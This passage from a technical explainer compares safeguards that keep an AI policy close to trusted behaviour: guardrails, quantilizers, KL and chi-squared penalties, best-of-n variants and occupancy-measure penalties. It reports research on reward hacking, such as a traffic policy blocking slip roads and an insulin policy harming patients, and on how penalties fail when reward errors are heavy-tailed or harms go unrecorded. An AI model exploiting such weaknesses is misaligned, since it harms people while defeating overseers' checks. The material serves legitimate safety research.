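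Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need c below about 0.00005. When c was very small, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When c was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

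Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems, since a simple theory that fits all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities of the theories and search for the plausible one that predicts the most harm. The network would make mistakes, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to find actions the network wrongly rates as safe, which is the optimizer's curse again, applied to estimates of harm.

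The guardrail also depends on accurate records. One theory may hold that a variable shows when harm occurs, and another that it shows when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, no data can tell these theories apart, and a guardrail with a small enough c keeps both. Once a harm goes unrecorded, the data start to favour the theory about records, under which an unrecorded harm does not count. The trading desks whose records vanished after a loss are an example.

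## Limits on departure from trusted behaviour

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the guardrail protect against a harm only if one of their theories predicts it. A limit on how far a policy may depart from trusted behaviour needs no theory of the harm. Suppose one of the things a firm's experienced traders do ruins the firm about once in a million decisions, and nobody knows which. If a new policy takes each action at most ten times as often as the traders do, each of its decisions is at most ten times as likely to ruin the firm, or about one in 100,000.

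The traders' record can give a rough upper limit on the probability of a harm that has never occurred. After 24,000 decisions without a ruinous loss, the rule of three puts this limit at about 1 in 8,000 per decision. A cap of ten raises it to about 1 in 800.

### Three ways to measure departure

How well such a limit works depends on what it measures. Let p₀ be the probability of the harm under trusted behaviour, here one in a million, and let p be its probability under the new policy.

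If the density ratio is at most 10, no action becomes more than ten times as frequent. Each action's chance of causing the harm stays the same, so p ≤ 10p₀ = 0.001%.

The chi-squared divergence equals the policy's average density ratio minus 1, so this cap implies a divergence of at most 9. Now suppose we know only the divergence. Grouping all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm" cannot increase it, so

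(p − p₀)² / [p₀(1 − p₀)] ≤ 9

This gives p ≤ p₀ + 3√p₀, or about 0.3%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the policy's average of the logarithm of the density ratio, so the cap implies a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or 2.30. The same grouping gives

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ 2.30

The two sides are equal at p = 0.203, so a limit on KL alone allows the harm to happen about 20% of the time.

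| Probability under trusted behaviour | Density ratio at most 10 | Chi-squared at most 9 | KL at most 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 13% |

The probability of harm that the KL limit allows hardly falls as the harm gets rarer under trusted behaviour, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the increase in probability. Making a one-in-a-million event 200,000 times as likely raises its density ratio from 1 to 200,000, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 12.2. To guarantee through KL alone that the event's probability stays at or below one in 100,000, the limit would have to be about 0.000014 instead of 2.30.

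### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned the density cap into a design for AI systems, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the motivating case of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses as follows:

1. Start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a careful person might do.
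2. Rank the actions by estimated value.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_b(a)c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected loss at most 1/q, or ten, times that of the trusted behaviour, even if the designer does not know what the loss is. No other policy with this guarantee has a higher estimated value. The guarantee would fail if a policy took some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted behaviour does, because the loss might fall on that action alone. Within this limit, a policy gets the highest estimated value by giving as much probability as it can to the highest-ranked actions, as a quantilizer does.

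*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If the heap has 1,000 apples and a quantilizer picks one at random from the best-looking 100, it takes the rotten one at most 1 per cent of the time. A maximizer always takes the rotten one if it looks best.

Sampling from the top-rated trusted actions keeps much of the apparent gain from taking the best one. If the estimated values of the trusted actions are normally distributed, the top 10 per cent average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1 per cent average 2.67, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. Going from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent therefore increases the estimated gain by about half, but makes the limit on hidden losses ten times as loose.

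The cap limits unprecedented successes as strictly as unprecedented harms. If trusted behaviour solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the related objection that making a system optimize less strongly restricts all its planning and execution, so the safety gained is unlikely to justify the lost performance. The paper describes a narrower restriction, which limits how far ahead training rewards a system for planning and can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

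The guarantee also assumes that anything the value estimate leaves out can only be harmful. The forum post *when to use quantilization* adds that the people who provide the trusted behaviour may forget some failures when they write the reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Without some such assumption, no strategy can guarantee good performance.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

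Language-model developers usually limit departure from the starting model with a KL penalty. Training maximizes the average reward-model score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Developers hope that the reward model's errors stay small near the starting model's usual answers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. Take all the answers that the reward model overrates by more than some large amount t, and raise their combined probability to 10/t. They then add at least 10 to the average score, however large t is. The KL cost is roughly

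(10/t) × ln[(10/t) / (original probability of such answers)]

The next table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

| t | Share of overrated answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
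| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty falls towards zero while the policy keeps its extra score. The policy's answers are almost always the same as before, so their average true quality is no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The last column shows that a chi-squared penalty would have penalised such a policy extremely heavily.

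If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes average quality grow without bound. Independence matters as much as the light tail. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the mean. Even if these errors are normally distributed, average zero at every quality level and have a standard deviation of 2, the highest scores go mostly to middling answers that the reward model overrates. Selecting ever more strongly for high scores then brings average quality back to where it started.

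Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, though the one for random strings was ambiguous for the larger model. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The chat model was so unlikely to write the best string they found that using it in 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

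Catastrophic Goodhart therefore does not explain the overoptimization that other researchers have measured in language models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depend on true quality, as in the example of middling answers. They also point out that their disastrous policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training might not find them. Limiting the range of the reward would rule them out, but this causes a problem where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A trading system whose reward has a lower limit, for example, gets no extra penalty for losses beyond that limit.

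*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses models that learn from an automatic checker of their answers, makes a more basic criticism. The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more of them while staying within that limit.

### Chi-squared penalties for language models

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead. Suppose scores lie between 0 and R, and the penalty is β times half the divergence. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

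max{0, (score − λ)/β}

where λ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This number is never below −β, so the density ratio is never above 1 + R/β. A KL penalty multiplies probabilities by an exponential function of the score, and the ratio can reach about exp(R/β).

This makes the chi-squared penalty much safer than the earlier bound of 0.3% suggests. That bound used only the size of the divergence, but when scores have a limited range, the policy that maximizes the penalized score also obeys a density cap. Suppose a harmful answer has a starting probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1 and every other answer 0:

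| β | Probability under a chi-squared penalty | Probability under a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 91,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 48,000 | 99.8% |

Raising β would make the KL penalty safer, but the policy would then gain less from correct scores. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among a few answers. In a version with 100 comparisons, the starting model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives a bad answer, worth 0, in 0.5 per cent of cases, and this answer is missing from the comparisons. The reward model scores the decent answer correctly but mistakenly gives the bad one a 1. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the bad answer 60 per cent of the time with a KL penalty and 3.5 per cent of the time with a chi-squared penalty.

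Their practical method, χPO, changes one line of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β ln z as an answer's implied reward, where z is its density ratio. χPO uses β(z + ln z) instead. At β = 0.1, an answer's ratio must rise from 1 to 22,026 to increase its implied reward by 1 under DPO, but only to 8.8 under χPO.

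Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy we want to match, rather than every possible policy. Pessimistic algorithms in offline reinforcement learning have the same kind of guarantee. The result assumes that the set of policies includes the best policy under the penalty. Its bound on the data needed grows exponentially with the range of the reward, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of how people compare answers.

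They tested both methods on summarizing forum posts, with a language model of about a billion parameters. The table gives the summaries' win rates against a baseline, as judged by another model, GPT-4o, and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
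| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty better than DPO, although its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05. The test measures average quality, so it gives no direct evidence about rare harms.

There are alternatives to both penalties. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features in the reward model differ from those of the starting model's answers. This penalty has much the same form as the one in pessimistic value iteration, and it penalizes a given difference most in directions where the features of the starting model's answers vary little.

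*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the limit on departure with a penalty on policies whose score changes sharply when their parameters change slightly. With separate tuning for three model sizes, this generally beat a KL penalty, by the widest margin when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference model worked slightly better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* objects that sensitivity to the parameters is not the same as correctness. The theory connecting the two assumes, among other conditions, continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, whereas a language model chooses from a list of words. A gradient penalty also has no density cap, so the bound on unobserved harms does not apply.

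### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers can also apply a cap when the model answers a question, without retraining it. Best-of-n sampling, described earlier, does this implicitly. It can select an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so the probability of selecting it is at most n times its probability in a single sample. With 8,192 samples, a one-in-a-million answer can be selected up to 0.8 per cent of the time. Generating more answers to improve quality also loosens the cap.

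*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a method called *inference-time pessimism*. The method samples n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to max{0, (score − λ)/β}.

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the highest possible score R is 1, and β = 0.2. The weights must average 1, so λ = 0.43. The method always accepts the first kind, accepts the second 29 per cent of the time and the third 12 per cent, and never accepts the fourth. It therefore returns the four kinds in 71, 21, 8 and 0 per cent of cases, whereas best-of-n would nearly always return the first. The density cap is about 1 + R/β, or 6 here, however many answers the model generates.

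Huang and colleagues also bound the loss in quality. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the starting model's answers, measured as the square root of the mean squared error. Let C be the average density ratio of the policy we want to match. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for best-of-n with scores between 0 and 1 is

C/n + ε√n

The first term falls because a good answer is more likely to appear among more samples. The second rises because more samples include more answers that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.15 for 100 samples and 1.0, the whole range of scores, for 10,000. For inference-time pessimism with the best β, the bound is about 0.07 once the number of samples is large enough. Provably, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, given only the reward model's average error and the coverage.

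Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. They repeatedly drew random samples of up to 8,192 of these answers and chose among them with four reward models. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the starting model, and inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimism by 12.4 per cent. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many differences were within the margin of error, and the researchers picked the best β for each comparison. They suspect that the tasks suit best-of-n because an answer is either right or wrong.

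*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic form of best-of-n. It adapts a technique for exploration in which one network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. Large prediction errors indicate unfamiliar inputs, so the method lowers the scores of answers that produce large errors. The proofs that the method improves on best-of-n cover only simplified linear and two-layer networks.

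### Many decisions in a row

A cap on each decision is much weaker than a cap on the whole sequence. Suppose a harm requires six choices in a row, each with a probability of 10 per cent under trusted behaviour. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in a million. If the cap allows each choice to become up to 10 times as likely, a policy can make all six every time, so the harm can become certain.

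Jiang and Xie give the general rule that capping the ratio of the policy's probability to trusted behaviour's at C per decision allows a ratio of up to C^H over H decisions. This stays moderate only if C exceeds 1 by no more than a small multiple of 1/H. To keep the ratio for 100 decisions below 10, each decision needs a cap of 1.023. One could instead cap the ratio for each complete plan, as a quantilizer does if it samples whole plans. But with a cap of 10, the policy can fix the outcomes of at most three decisions that trusted behaviour makes by coin flip, because fixing three multiplies a plan's probability by 2³ = 8 and fixing four multiplies it by 2⁴ = 16.

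Small changes in a policy's actions can also add up, because each action affects which states come next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a simulated insulin pump whose stated reward gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step took similar actions, but it moved patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize differences from the trusted policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

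Their theorem covers any stated reward that correlates with the true reward under trusted behaviour. If the correlation is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [stated gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the rewards it earns. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a stated gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A stated gain of 0.5 guarantees only that the true loss is at most 0.125. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on differences in actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

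They tested the penalties in five settings, each with a flawed stated reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, the stated reward was average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
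|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

Measuring occupancy instead of actions made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared, except in the tomato task, where both mattered. For the chatbot, each episode is a single answer, so measuring occupancy is the same as measuring actions, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between occupancy and actions to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. They used the true reward to choose the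 strength of each penalty, which a real designer could not do because the true reward would be unknown.

### When trusted behaviour includes the harm

Every bound in this section is a multiple of the risk that trusted behaviour already carries. In the log with actions A, B and C, 42 per cent of the 24,000 decisions are C, so a cap of 2.4 permits a policy to take C every time. The chance that a decision loses 40,000 then rises from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 20,000, a factor of 2.4, so the guarantee still holds. But these losses, which average 0.83 per decision under the recorded behaviour, average 2 when the policy always takes C. That is more than the 1.2 that C otherwise earns.

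A quantilizer does badly on this log if it ranks actions by their recorded averages and the log contains no losses. With q = 0.1, it keeps the eight or so B actions that look better than C and fills the rest of its quota with C. It then takes C about 99 per cent of the time and earns −0.79 per decision, compared with 0.08 for a policy that copies the log. With q = 0.5, it earns −0.51.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem does not apply here either. Across the decisions in this log, the correlation between apparent and true average rewards is about −0.16, because C looks best but is worst. Nobody could calculate this correlation from the log, since it depends on the loss missing from it.

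The cap would work well if the traders had mostly avoided C, even if they could not explain why. If they had taken C in 1 per cent of their decisions, a cap of 2.4 would limit C to 2.4 per cent of decisions and the chance of a loss to about 1 in 830,000 per decision.

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. In practice, designers often have to train a model to imitate trusted people, and small errors in that model can be larger than the probabilities of the rare harms the cap is meant to limit. Suppose the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most 0.001, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The model could then give a one-in-a-million harm a probability of about 0.1%, and a cap of 10 would allow that harm about 1% of the time.
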